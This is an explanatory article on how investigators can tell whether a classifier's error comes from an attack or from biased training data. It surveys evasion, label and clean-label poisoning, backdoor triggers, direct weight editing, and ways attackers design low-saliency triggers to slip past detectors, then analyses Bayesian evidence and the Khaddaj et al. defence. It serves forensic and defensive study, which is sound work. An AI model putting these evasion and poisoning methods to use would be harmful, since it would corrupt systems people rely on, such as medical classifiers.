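# How to tell whether a classifier's wrong output comes from an attack or from biased training data

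## How classifiers go wrong and how they are made to go wrong

A classifier is a machine learning model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter sorts messages into "spam" and "not spam", and a medical classifier might sort chest X-rays into "finding" (signs of disease) and "no finding". Every classifier makes mistakes, and most occur when the model is working as trained and nobody has interfered. Sometimes, though, an attacker deliberately causes a mistake by tampering with the training data, the input or the model. The right response depends on the cause. If a hospital's training data is flawed, the hospital needs better data. If the hospital is under attack, it needs to find the intruder, and retraining the model on data that the intruder can still reach may achieve nothing.

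### From labelled examples to a class

Developers usually build a classifier by supervised learning. They collect examples, label each one with its class, and run a training algorithm that adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how an input becomes an output. The algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the outputs are from the labels. After deployment, the model receives new inputs without labels.

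The model does not go straight from input to class. For each class $k$ it computes a raw number $z_k$, and a standard formula, the softmax, converts these numbers into scores that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The system reports the class with the highest score or applies a threshold that its operators have chosen. With two classes, picking the highest score is the same as using a threshold of 0.5. A hospital that prefers false alarms to missed disease might lower the threshold for "finding" to 0.3. A film that scores 0.4 would then change from "no finding" to "finding", though the film and the weights are the same.

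The usual loss function takes, for each of the $N$ training examples, the score that the model gives to the labelled class $y_i$, and averages the negative logarithms:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

The loss is an average over the training examples, so a group that supplies 2% of the examples supplies 2% of the terms, and a model can do badly on that group without raising its overall loss much. The formula also ties scores to label frequencies. If the model cannot tell the films in some set apart, and 40% of them are labeled "finding", the loss is lowest when the model gives each of them a score of 0.4 for "finding". This holds even if half of those "finding" labels are false, because the training algorithm has no information about the truth except the labels.

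### Biased training data

Training data are biased when they misrepresent the cases that the model will be used on. This can happen through skewed sampling, where the data contain too few examples of some kind of case, or unusual ones. For example, a classifier of spoken commands trained mostly on recordings of adults will probably do worse with children.

In systematic label error, the examples may be a fair sample, but their labels are wrong in a consistent direction. Many people press the "spam" button to get rid of newsletters they signed up for, and a filter trained on those clicks will learn to classify newsletters as spam. Random labeling errors do less harm because they partly cancel out.

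A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. If nearly every photograph of a cow shows it standing on grass, a model can reduce its loss by detecting grass. It will then do well on more photographs from the same source but fail on a cow on a beach. The three forms of bias overlap, so a single error can come from more than one of them. The grass shortcut, for example, exists because the collection has too few cows on beaches. Ordinary errors can also occur without bias, since some inputs are hard and even a model trained on excellent data will get some of them wrong.

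### The routes of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides a standard vocabulary for attacks. It classifies them by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage at which the attack happens. It explicitly excludes design and implementation flaws that cause failures without an adversary, so it covers attacks in detail but not biased training data.

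**Evasion** happens at deployment. The attacker leaves the model alone and alters the input, usually so slightly that a person would still classify it correctly. In the classic formulation the attacker starts from an input $x$, picks a wrong class $t$, and looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that makes the model $f$ output it:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) = t$$

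An attacker who has the model can calculate how each pixel affects the score and change the pixels accordingly. An attacker who can only query the model can estimate these effects from the scores it returns or, if the service returns only the final class, search for the boundary where the class changes. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent query-based techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also craft the attack on a substitute model and transfer it to the real one. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which added noise changed the prediction for an X-ray from normal to abnormal.

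Attackers outside the laboratory often use cruder methods than this. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing-page detector that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them. Attackers had made these with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, although a bad camera can also blur an image.

In **poisoning**, the attacker adds, alters or relabels training examples to change what the model learns. Some attackers try to make the model worse for everyone, which a fall in overall accuracy usually reveals. The kinds of poisoning that matter more here cause particular errors and leave the rest of the model's behaviour mostly intact.

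The simplest attack uses false labels. An attacker who controls the labels and wants the model to misclassify a particular input can add several similar examples with the wrong label to the training data, and the model will learn the wrong answer.

Attackers can often supply training examples but not choose their labels. For example, anyone can submit a file to a shared malware database, but antivirus signatures or some other external method determine its label. Clean-label poisoning works within this limit. Every poisoned example has a label that looks correct, so a reviewer who checks the labels will find no mistake. One technique, feature collision, slightly alters a photograph of a dog so that the model's internal representation of it is close to that of a specific cat photograph the attacker wants misclassified. A person still sees a dog and labels it "dog". Training the model on the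 altered photograph with that label tends to make it classify the cat as a dog too.

Subpopulation poisoning targets one subgroup. The attacker selects the group by shared features, or by clustering examples that are close together in a model's internal representation, then poisons examples from it. Vassilev and colleagues report that the effect generalises across the subgroup, that the attacker needs minimal knowledge of the model, and that the number of poisoned examples needed grows in proportion to the size of the subgroup. Attacking a small group therefore takes few poisoned examples. Failures in a small group also have little effect on overall accuracy, which is one reason developers may overlook them, whatever their cause.

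Poisoning requires some control over training, and Vassilev and colleagues consider it difficult to do in the real world. The cases they document involve systems that keep retraining on data that outsiders send them. For example, attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious emails would get through.

**Backdoors** combine interference at both stages. The attacker plants a behaviour that appears only when the input carries a particular pattern, the trigger. In the first demonstration, from 2017, researchers put a small patch on some of the training images and changed their labels to a target class; the model learned to associate the patch with the class, and afterwards any image with the patch went there. In another example, a street-sign classifier reads stop signs as speed limits only when a special sticker is on the sign. Abbasi, Zhang and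 colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, describe a backdoor by two measurements:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f(x)=y], \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \Pr[f(T(x)) = t]$$

Here $y$ is the correct class, $T(x)$ is the input with the trigger applied and $t$ is the attacker's class. The patch attack pushed the success rate close to one and left clean accuracy essentially unchanged, so routine testing on clean images does not reveal it. Triggers can also be ordinary objects, such as the sunglasses and earrings that have worked against face recognition. Some models that nobody has tampered with also respond to such patterns (natural backdoors, covered in a later section).

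**Direct editing of the weights** bypasses the training data. An attacker might alter a model file before the user downloads it, or send malicious updates to a model that several parties train jointly. Vassilev and colleagues call this "model poisoning" and class it with the other poisoning attacks. Investigators are better off treating it separately, because even an audit of every training example could miss it. Abbasi and colleagues point out that such an attack may leave no clear signature in the training data, and they cite work in which flipping a single bit was enough to implant a backdoor.

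### Three questions that people run together

In 2019, Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard listed eleven kinds of intentional machine learning failure, in which an adversary tries to subvert the system, and six kinds of unintentional failure, in which the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". Biased training data has no entry of its own among the six. The closest entries are a shift between the training environment and the real one, and testing under unrealistic conditions.

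NIST is now considering a similar division for its updated guidance, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, with one part for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. This is a sensible way to organise advice, but it is less helpful to someone who has a wrong output and does not yet know which part applies. The choice depends on intent, which is generally the last thing to become clear.

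The first of three steps is to determine whether the output is wrong at all. If a patient has a disease that is not yet visible on the image, "no finding" is correct about the image but false about the patient. Whether it counts as an error depends on which of the two the developers meant the label to describe.

Next comes the question of what produced the output: the training data, the input or the weights. This is a question about causes, and in principle one answers it by changing one thing and holding the others fixed. Would the same model have given the right class for an unaltered input? Would a model trained on corrected labels? More than one answer can be yes, as with a backdoor, which needs both the planted behaviour and the trigger. (Training data act through the weights, of course. "Weights" here means a change that training did not produce. The decision threshold deserves a check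 too, since a change there can flip the class by itself.)

The last question is whether someone put that cause there on purpose. Each location allows both answers:

| Where the cause lies | Nobody arranged the error | Someone arranged it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Skewed sampling, systematic label error, shortcuts | Poisoning, including a backdoor planted through the data |
| Input | Blur, noise, an unusual angle | Evasion, or the trigger of a backdoor |
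| Weights | A corrupted file, a faulty conversion | Direct editing |

The answer in one column cannot be inferred from the answers in the other two. If a model's digital fingerprint does not match the one its creators gave, the file has changed, but the mismatch does not show who changed it or why. Siva Kumar and colleagues mention such a mismatch in a model from a public collection and take it as a sign of tampering, which it may have been. A person can also do something deliberately without intending the error that results. A technician who discards all blurry X-rays to improve the data may remove most of the images of patients who were too ill to hold still. Because the technician did not intend the resulting bias, this is still an ordinary error.

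### An invented case

Suppose that a hospital uses a classifier to read chest X-rays, with the threshold at 0.5. A woman of twenty-six comes in with a fever. Her film scores 0.38 for "finding", and the system reports "no finding". Two days later a CT scan shows pneumonia, and a radiologist who goes back to the original film can see it there. So the output was wrong. The hospital's records also show that the classifier often misses disease in women under thirty. (The case is invented, but published studies of X-ray classifiers, which come up later, report gaps of this general kind.)

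The developers trained the model on 200,000 films, of which 4,000 came from women under thirty. Disease is visible on 500 of those 4,000, but a check of the labels shows that 300 of the 500 were labelled "no finding", leaving only 200, or 40%, with the right label. If the model can recognise films of sick young women as a group but cannot tell the correctly labelled ones from the others, the loss function will push their scores towards 0.4, which is below the threshold and close to this patient's score. The wrong labels are therefore a plausible cause, though a full investigation would still have to check the input and the weights.

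In one scenario without an attack, paying radiologists to label 200,000 films was too expensive, so the developers wrote a program that searched old written reports for disease names. Most of the young women had attended one clinic, where the doctors used abbreviations that the program did not recognise. When it recognised nothing in a report, it entered "no finding".

In a hostile case, the program worked properly, but a rival firm paid a data contractor's employee to make the product fail. The employee had permission to edit the label file. He filtered it by age and sex, picked 300 films of sick women under thirty, and changed their labels from "finding" to "no finding". This attack is subpopulation poisoning with false labels.

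The 300 films could be the same in both histories. The two label files would then be identical, so the same training run would produce the same model, and the patient's film would score 0.38 in either case.

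## Why one wrong output says little about its cause

Nobody could tell the hospital's honest history from its hostile one by looking at the patient's score. The point does not depend on a contrived example. The general argument is this:

1. An output depends only on the input and the weights.
2. Many different histories can lead to the same weights.
3. Intent is a fact about a person. It is not a property of the function that the model computes.
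4. So the output alone cannot show that anyone intended it.

Each of the premises needs some qualification.

Premise 1 is incomplete. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, a proposal for investigating AI systems after an incident, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) point out that a replay may also depend on the model version, preprocessing, settings and random seed. The argument still holds, because these factors add more places where an accident or an attacker could have produced the output.

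Premise 2 has a literature of its own, which grew out of a question about privacy: if someone asks a company to remove her data from a model, can the company prove that it did? Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argued that the weights cannot prove it. Training usually goes in steps. Each step takes a small batch of $b$ examples and moves the weights $w$ against the average gradient of the loss, with a step size $\eta$:

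$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\nabla_w L(w_t;\, x_i, y_i)$$

A training step uses only the average gradient of its batch, so a different batch with the same average changes the weights in the same way. Thudi and colleagues searched for such substitute batches, a procedure they call forging, and reached nearly the same weights without the examples in question. For this reason, *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) still treats claims about training data as possible to fake.

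Forging is harder than it sounds, though. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) compared the errors left by forging with the small differences that arise from honestly repeating the same training. When the forger replaced a whole batch, the forging errors were several orders of magnitude larger. In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) proved that under mild assumptions the set of usable substitutes shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^{(d-r)/2}$, where $\epsilon$ is the mismatch in the gradient that the forger will accept, $d$ is the number of input dimensions, and $r$ is a smaller number that depends on the model. With $d-r=100$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, that factor is $10^{-100}$, so two unrelated datasets are unlikely to produce the same weights by chance.

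But the argument does not depend on forging. In the hospital case, the two datasets are identical, and only the origin of 300 labels differs. An investigator with a single output also does not know the weights, and a vast number of different sets of weights would put this film below the threshold. Outputs can even suggest training data that the model never had. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* describes an image generator that produced pictures of SpongeBob although its training data contained none.

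Premise 3 is true, but the argument rules out only proof of intent and leaves open how strong the evidence can be. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on detecting backdoors, is consistent with the premise. It uses the term "natural vulnerabilities" for untampered models because "trojan" implies that someone meant to manipulate the model. But people often infer intentions from objects. The ink of a forged signature contains no intention, yet a bank can reasonably conclude from it that somebody meant to deceive the bank. A wrong output might likewise be far more probable if someone arranged it than if nobody did.

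### Errors that seem too specific to be accidental

In February 2025, some iPhone owners found that when they dictated "racist", the word "Trump" appeared briefly before the correct word replaced it. Apple said its speech recognition models may show words with some phonetic overlap, and that other words with an "r" triggered the same bug, according to Associated Press' *Apple to fix iPhone dictation glitch* (2025). Peter Bell, a professor of speech technology, called this explanation "just not plausible" in BBC's *Apple AI tool transcribed the word 'racist' as 'Trump'* (2025). He said the two words don't sound enough alike, and that Apple would have trained its English model on hundreds of thousands of hours of speech. He suspected that somebody with access to the process was responsible. John Burkey, another commentator, thought it was probably a prank, and in TechRadar's *iPhones are replacing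 'Trump' with 'racist' during dictation* he asks only whether someone slipped it into the data or the code.

Bell may well be right, but he relies on what he knows about speech models and the amount of English data, not only on the output. He also acknowledged that in a language with fewer resources, the same output could come from a training problem.

Facebook's Burmese translation fits that description. In 2020, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Myanmar, it translated his name into an English obscenity. According to the Irish Times article *Facebook: Technical error caused vulgar translation of Chinese leader's name*, the company said that the name was missing from its Burmese data, so the system guessed, and that similar words beginning with "xi" and "shi" produced the same obscenity. If so, a gap in the data caused an error that looked as targeted as Apple's. Both accounts come from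 companies with a reason to prefer an innocent explanation, and the Associated Press could not reproduce Apple's dictation error a day after it emerged.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues examined a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard image collection. About a fifth of the collection's horse pictures had a source tag in a corner, and the classifier had learned to rely on the tag. When the researchers pasted it onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the output changed from "car" to "horse". The tag had not been planted as an attack, but anyone who saw only this result would have reason to suspect a backdoor. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the images came from an automatic crawl of Flickr, where horse photographs very often had a copyright watermark, and the organisers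 and participants of the PASCAL VOC challenge overlooked this for many years.

Selective reporting also makes accidents look deliberate. A dictation service makes a huge number of mistakes, most of them dull, and people post videos of the ones that seem meaningful. It is much less surprising for some mistake like this to occur somewhere than for a particular one to occur in a particular place. Investigators usually hear about an error only after the public has picked it out.

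### Right outputs and steered outputs

An output is steered, in the sense used here, if someone deliberately arranged for the model to give it. Whether it is steered and whether it is right are separate matters, and all four combinations occur:

| | Nobody steered it | Someone steered it |
|---|---|---|
| **Right output** | A classifier calls a horse a horse, perhaps because of the tag in the corner | A sender rewords a legitimate newsletter so that a spam filter stops blocking it |
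| **Wrong output** | A model that relies on grass fails to recognise a cow on a beach | A sticker makes a backdoored model read a stop sign as a speed limit |

The newsletter is an example of steering through the input. Poisoning can also produce correct results. Suppose a healthy 24-year-old woman has a harmless shadow on her film, and a model trained on correct labels would have scored it 0.55 and raised a false alarm. In the hostile history, the employee's false labels might push that score down to 0.4, so the model would correctly report "no finding" because of the sabotage.

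An investigator who collects only the errors will therefore miss some of an attack's effects. A correct output also doesn't show that the model works as its developers intended. The horse classifier, for example, scored very well on horses. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that test data often contain the same misleading correlations as the training data, which keeps accuracy high during testing.

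### What confidence scores and saliency maps can add

An investigator can usually get more than the predicted class, such as the model's confidence scores. A single score has the same weakness as a single class, but several scores can reveal more. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) placed objects on ten varied backgrounds and found that the model's confidence held steady for trigger objects but fluctuated for clean ones. The paper attributes this to shortcut learning, in which training ties one uniform pattern firmly to one class. An accidental shortcut as uniform as the horse tag might therefore give steady scores too.

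A saliency map marks the parts of an input that contributed most to the output. Lapuschkin and colleagues used such maps to find the tag. The map for the classifier that had learned the tag concentrated on the lower left corner. The map for a second model, a neural network, concentrated on the horse and rider. Cutting the tag out of the image weakened the first model's decision and left the second's almost unchanged, which is solid evidence about what each model used.

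The map doesn't show why the tag was there. If an attacker had pasted the tag onto the horse photographs, the model would have learned the same association and the map would have marked the same corner. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) treats backdoors and accidental shortcuts together as faults to repair, and *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) suggests that defences against either could work on the other. This similarity helps with repairing a model but makes it harder to tell whether someone attacked it. SentiNet, a backdoor detector that Abbasi and colleagues describe, finds a highly salient region and pastes it onto other inputs to see whether they change class too. It would probably flag the horse tag as a trigger.

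Saliency maps can fail even to show what the model used. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as reliant if adding the signal made it assign more than 85% of suitable inputs to the associated class, and as normal if that share stayed below 10% for every class and signal. They then tested saliency methods, scores for named concepts, and rankings of influential training examples. When the investigator knew which signal to look for, the saliency and concept methods could detect the tag and the stripes but did worse with the blur. When the signal was unknown, none of the three methods was reliable. Saliency methods also marked signals that a normal model did not rely on.

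The same team ran a blinded study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. None of the explanations tested helped participants who had received no hint about the signal. Among those given a hint, only the concept scores helped, and only when the signal was visible. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disagrees in part. It proposes another way of scoring explanations and argues that some may detect unknown signals. Even if that is right, a better explanation would reveal the tag sooner but would not show where it came from.

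### The arithmetic of suspicion

If an output cannot prove an attack, one can still ask how far a piece of evidence should raise suspicion. Bayes' rule answers this, and it is simplest in terms of odds. Let $A$ mean that an error is an attack, $O$ that it is an ordinary error, and $E$ the evidence:

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(O\mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(O)} \times \frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid O)}$$

The first factor on the right is the odds of an attack before seeing the evidence, which depend on the base rate (the share of errors caused by attacks). The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under an attack than under ordinary error. The score of 0.38 has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 for the two hospital histories, so it leaves the odds between them unchanged.

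Suppose that 1 error in 1,000 is an attack, and that a test flags 95% of attacks and 5% of ordinary errors. These figures are invented. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05, so it multiplies the odds of an attack by 19. Out of 100,000 errors, 100 are attacks, and the test flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary errors, so only 95 of the 5,090 flagged errors, or about 1.9%, are attacks.

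Axelsson made this point about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day, with two intrusions affecting ten records each. For two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine, a detector that caught every intrusion could raise a false alarm on only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at the same false-alarm rate, the share of genuine alarms would fall only to 58%. The false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. The same holds for the classifier, where raising the test's detection rate from 95% to 100% increases the share of genuine alarms from 1.9% to 2.0%, while cutting its false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% increases the share to 16%.

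Is the assumed test realistic? *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) gives a rough yardstick. Its detector reached an AUROC of between 0.88 and 0.98 on four kinds of evasion attack, AUROC being the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked input above a random clean one. If the detector's readings for attacked and clean inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a test with rates of 95% and 5% has an AUROC of about 0.99, so the assumed test is slightly better than these. There is a further catch. Experiments of this sort usually compare attacks with clean inputs, most of which the model gets right. An investigator has to compare attacks with ordinary errors, which often come from odd inputs and may set off more alarms. (Measured false-alarm rates come later.)

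The base rate is even less certain, because it varies so much between systems. Spammers constantly attack spam filters, and if 1 error in 10 were an attack, a single flag would mean a 68% chance that the error was one. For a hospital's X-ray classifier, 1 in 1,000 could be far too high. The base rate also has to be the share of errors that are attacks, not the share of inputs. If a model gets 1 input in 100 wrong and 1 in 100,000 is a successful attack, then 1 error in 1,000 is an attack.

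### Several flags, and attackers who know the test

More tests help a great deal if they are independent, meaning that once the cause is fixed, one flag does not make another more likely. The likelihood ratios then multiply, and two flags give 19 × 19 = 361. But tests often share a weakness. According to Abbasi and colleagues, some methods that localise or reconstruct a trigger give false positives on legitimate but unusual inputs, so a strange but honest film could set off several at once. Suppose that an ordinary error which has set off one test has a 50% chance of setting off the next, while the figure for attacks stays at 95%. Each further flag then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.9:

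| Flags | Probability of attack, independent tests | Probability of attack, overlapping tests |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Two | 26.5% | 3.5% |
| Three | 87.3% | 6.4% |

In the extreme case, where the second test always repeats the verdict of the first, it adds nothing and the probability stays at 1.9%.

Attackers can change the figures too. Abbasi and colleagues note that an attacker who expects saliency-based detection can design a trigger with low saliency. If this cuts the test's detection rate from 95% to 5%, a flag is equally likely under both causes, and the probability of attack stays at 0.1%. If it cuts the rate to 1%, a flag becomes evidence against an attack. A missing flag also stops being reassuring. This is probably the more dangerous change, because the people running the test may not know that anyone has adapted to it. Axelsson expected attacks on detectors to increase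 as more of them came into use. He also recalled old advice that an intruder facing a burglar alarm should try his luck during normal operation, when the staff are used to false alarms.

One flag still makes an attack about nineteen times as likely as before, which may justify a closer look even though the probability is only 1.9%. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes how acting on every signal is costly, while ignoring them all makes the detector useless. It analyses waiting-time policies as a response. For a classifier, one natural policy is to wait and see whether more errors of the same kind turn up.

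### What a series of errors adds

Unlike a single error, errors in a series can repeat, lean in one direction, share a target and benefit someone. These features look suspicious, but biased data can produce all of them.

If nearly all of a spam filter's mistakes mark legitimate email as spam, they have a systematic cause. But that cause could be an attack or biased training data, since training labels from users who report newsletters as spam would produce the same one-sided mistakes.

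Repeated errors are weaker evidence of an attack than they may seem. A model with fixed weights and settings gives the same answer to the same input every time, and usually similar answers to similar inputs, whatever caused the flaw. Fifty errors from one flaw are therefore not fifty independent pieces of evidence. For example, Facebook's explanation for the repeated errors on Burmese words beginning with "xi" and "shi" does not involve an attacker.

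Errors that share a target can be more informative, depending on how narrow the target is. Skewed sampling and bad labels tend to harm whole groups, such as young women or speakers of a language with little data. If a face recognition system fails on one person but works on everyone who resembles her, in the same light and with the same camera, a targeted attack explains the failure better than a gap in the data does. It isn't safe to infer biased data from errors across a whole group, though, because subpopulation poisoning can cause them too.

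Almost any run of errors benefits somebody, so finding a beneficiary after the errors are known is weak evidence of an attack. The evidence is stronger if the investigator named the suspect beforehand, or if the suspect also had access to the data or the model, though no output can show that access.

The hospital's case has all four features. The classifier's errors change "finding" to "no finding", they recur, they fall on one group, young women, and a rival firm gains from them. But the rival would gain just as much if the only cause were a program that could not read abbreviations.

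## Why full access to the data and the model may not be enough

Suppose an investigator has the whole training set and every weight in the model, rather than just its outputs. She can check the labels, retrain the model without the examples she distrusts, and see whether the error goes away. This makes it much easier to find out what produced the error, but she may still be unable to tell whether anyone caused it deliberately.

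Suppose a training set contains 400 chest X-rays of one patient group, 20 from each of 20 hospitals, and 100 of them show disease but are labeled "no finding". Clinicians may have missed the disease in those 100 films, or they may have read every film correctly and someone later changed the labels. If both histories produce identical images and labels, row by row, then the same training run gives the same model and the same outputs, as in the earlier hospital case. Any test of the images, labels and weights, including tests that nobody has invented yet, will therefore give the same result in both histories.

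The histories can differ only in records outside the images and labels. In the hostile history, the clinicians' original reports still describe the disease. The label file may have an edit history, and the server may have logged who opened the file. The column naming each film's hospital is also outside the images and labels, and a later section describes a test that uses it.

The images and labels can still be evidence, because honest mistakes may be much more likely than an attack to produce them, or much less likely. Suppose disease is visible on 200 of the 400 films, faintly on 100 and plainly on the other 100, and 90 of the 100 false labels are on faint films. Clinicians mostly miss faint disease, so honest mistakes would look roughly like this. Someone who picked 100 of the 200 films at random would hit about 50 faint ones and almost never 90. The data therefore favour honest mistakes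 over a saboteur who picked films at random, but not over one who chose faint films so that his changes would pass for mistakes. The investigator can get evidence from the data only by assuming something about how clinicians make mistakes and how an attacker would choose films.

### A planted trigger is also a feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about backdoors in general. Many earlier defences borrowed from robust statistics, which assumes that most of the data come from a known distribution and that an adversary picked the rest. If untampered measurements follow a bell curve, a clump of points far out in the tail is suspicious. But nobody has a comparable description of what photographs look like, so there is no agreed standard for calling a planted photograph an outlier.

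Their definition of a backdoor attack limits how much of the training set the attacker may alter, but not what the trigger may look like. Khaddaj and colleagues claim that, without information about the structure of the clean data, a trigger is indistinguishable from a feature that was there already. They support this with definitions and demonstrations and do not prove it as a theorem, but the logic is short:

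1. Take any training set that an attacker could produce.
2. An honest collection could have produced the same set, in a world where the pattern occurs naturally and usually comes with that label.
3. A detector that sees only the training set must give the same answer in both cases, so it either misses the attack or raises a false alarm.
4. Only an assumption that makes one of the two cases impossible or improbable can separate them.

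In one demonstration, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels as they were. Models trained on the result leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared on something else. Yet a cat in a hat with the label "cat" is a perfectly acceptable training example, and it's hard to say why a detector should object to it. In the other demonstration they changed nothing in the training set. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph was enough to make an ImageNet model answer "tennis ball". (Natural backdoors of this kind are common, according to *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), and a later section deals with them.)

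Step 2 requires only a possible world, not a probable one. If 1% of the images in a collection have the same small red square and all of these are labelled "dog", hardly anyone would believe that the squares occurred naturally. Khaddaj and colleagues can accept this, because their point is that the judgement relies on knowledge of how photographs come about, which the training set doesn't contain.

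### What earlier defences assume

Khaddaj and colleagues sort earlier defences into four groups, which rely on different assumptions. The first looks for poisoned examples that lie apart from the others in the model's internal representation. The second searches for a particular kind of trigger, such as a small one. The third looks for training examples that don't help the model with the rest of the data. The fourth doesn't try to find poisoned examples. One defence in this group combines many models so that changing a few training examples cannot change the final answer. This gives a mathematical guarantee, but only if the natural features the model needs are common enough for the combined models to still learn them.

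The first two columns below follow their analysis. The accidents in the third are illustrations of how honest data can get caught too.

| What the defence assumes | What attack gets past it | What accident it may mistake for an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples form a separate group in the internal representation | One designed to keep them mixed with the clean examples | Films from one old scanner form a separate group |
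| The trigger is small, or has some other known form | A hat, which is large but looks natural | The source tag on the horse photographs |
| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones | Clean-label poisoning, if the altered examples still teach something true | A program that cannot read abbreviations enters false labels |
| Useful natural features occur in more examples than the attacker can alter | Any attack that alters more examples than the guarantee covers | A rare disease appears in only a few films, so the combined model ignores it |

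People who design defences worry mostly about the middle column, because an attack that gets through does damage. Someone who might accuse a contractor of sabotage has to worry just as much about the last column.

### The strongest-feature assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues then propose an assumption of their own, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "has cat ears" or "contains the red square". To measure its strength, let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average output on examples with feature $\phi$ when the model has trained on exactly $k$ other examples that have it. The output in question is the margin by which the model prefers the labelled class. The strength is the gain from one more example:

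$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

A rare dog breed is a strong feature because one more photograph of it helps a model a lot with that breed, while another photograph with sky in it changes very little.

There are good reasons for this assumption. A model trained on none of the poisoned examples does not respond to the trigger, and a model trained on all of them does, so the response must rise steeply somewhere in between. If another feature were even stronger, it would make a better trigger than the one the attacker planted, and a defender would have no reason to remove the planted one first.

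To find the strongest feature without knowing what it is, they trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the training set, and recorded how the output on every example depended on which other examples were present. A simple sum turned out to approximate this well:

$$\text{output on } z \;\approx\; \sum_{i \in S'} w_{z,i}$$

Here $S'$ is the random half, and the weight $w_{z,i}$ estimates the influence of training example $i$ on $z$, which is how much $i$ changed the model's output on $z$. Poisoned examples strongly influence each other because the model learns from each one the trigger that the others carry. The detector therefore looks for a group whose members influence each other much more than other examples influence them. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that if the trigger is the strongest feature by a large enough margin, and the influence estimates are accurate enough, the best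 group of the right size is exactly the set of poisoned examples.

In practice, nobody knows the right group size, and finding the best group exactly would take far too long. The practical version of the method instead runs an approximate search 1,000 times for each of several sizes and scores each example by how often it is in the chosen group. It then removes the highest-scoring 10% of examples and trains a new model on the rest.

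The defence was tested on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training images, against eight attacks that altered between 1.5% and 10% of those images. Before the defence was applied, accuracy on images with the trigger ranged from 11% to 76%. Afterwards it was between 83% and 85% for all eight attacks, while accuracy on clean images fell by about 2 to 3 percentage points. The best older defence did slightly better against six of the attacks but reached only 71% against one of the other two.

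The assumption failed in one of the eight experiments. In the other seven, estimated strength separated poisoned examples from clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.97, but in this one the AUROC was 0.61. The attack had altered 2,500 images, so each model trained on a random half of the data saw about 1,250 of them and learned the trigger so well that one more example made no difference. By the definition above, the trigger's strength was therefore close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets instead raised the AUROC to 0.99. The researchers could see that something was wrong because they had planted the trigger and knew where it was, which an investigator would not know.

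This procedure can help repair a model, but it is poorly suited to telling an attack from an accident. The smallest attacks altered 750 images and the procedure removed 5,000, so at least 4,250 of the removed images, or 85%, were unaltered. Losing a few thousand images does the model little harm, but it would be unreasonable to treat each removed image as evidence against whoever supplied it. As described, the procedure also can't show that a training set is clean, because it removes the highest-scoring 10% of any set, including one that nobody has touched.

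A strong natural shortcut would cause a worse problem. Suppose an attacker plants a weak trigger in a collection like the one with the horse photographs, and the source tag affects the model more than the trigger does. The assumption is then false, and the search may pick out the tagged horses and leave the planted examples in place. Removing the tag first is not a mistake by the reasoning of Khaddaj and colleagues, since anyone could paste it onto a car and get "horse". This is sensible for someone who wants a safe model, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether there was an attack, because the method doesn't distinguish planted features from natural ones.

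### Backdoors in the weights

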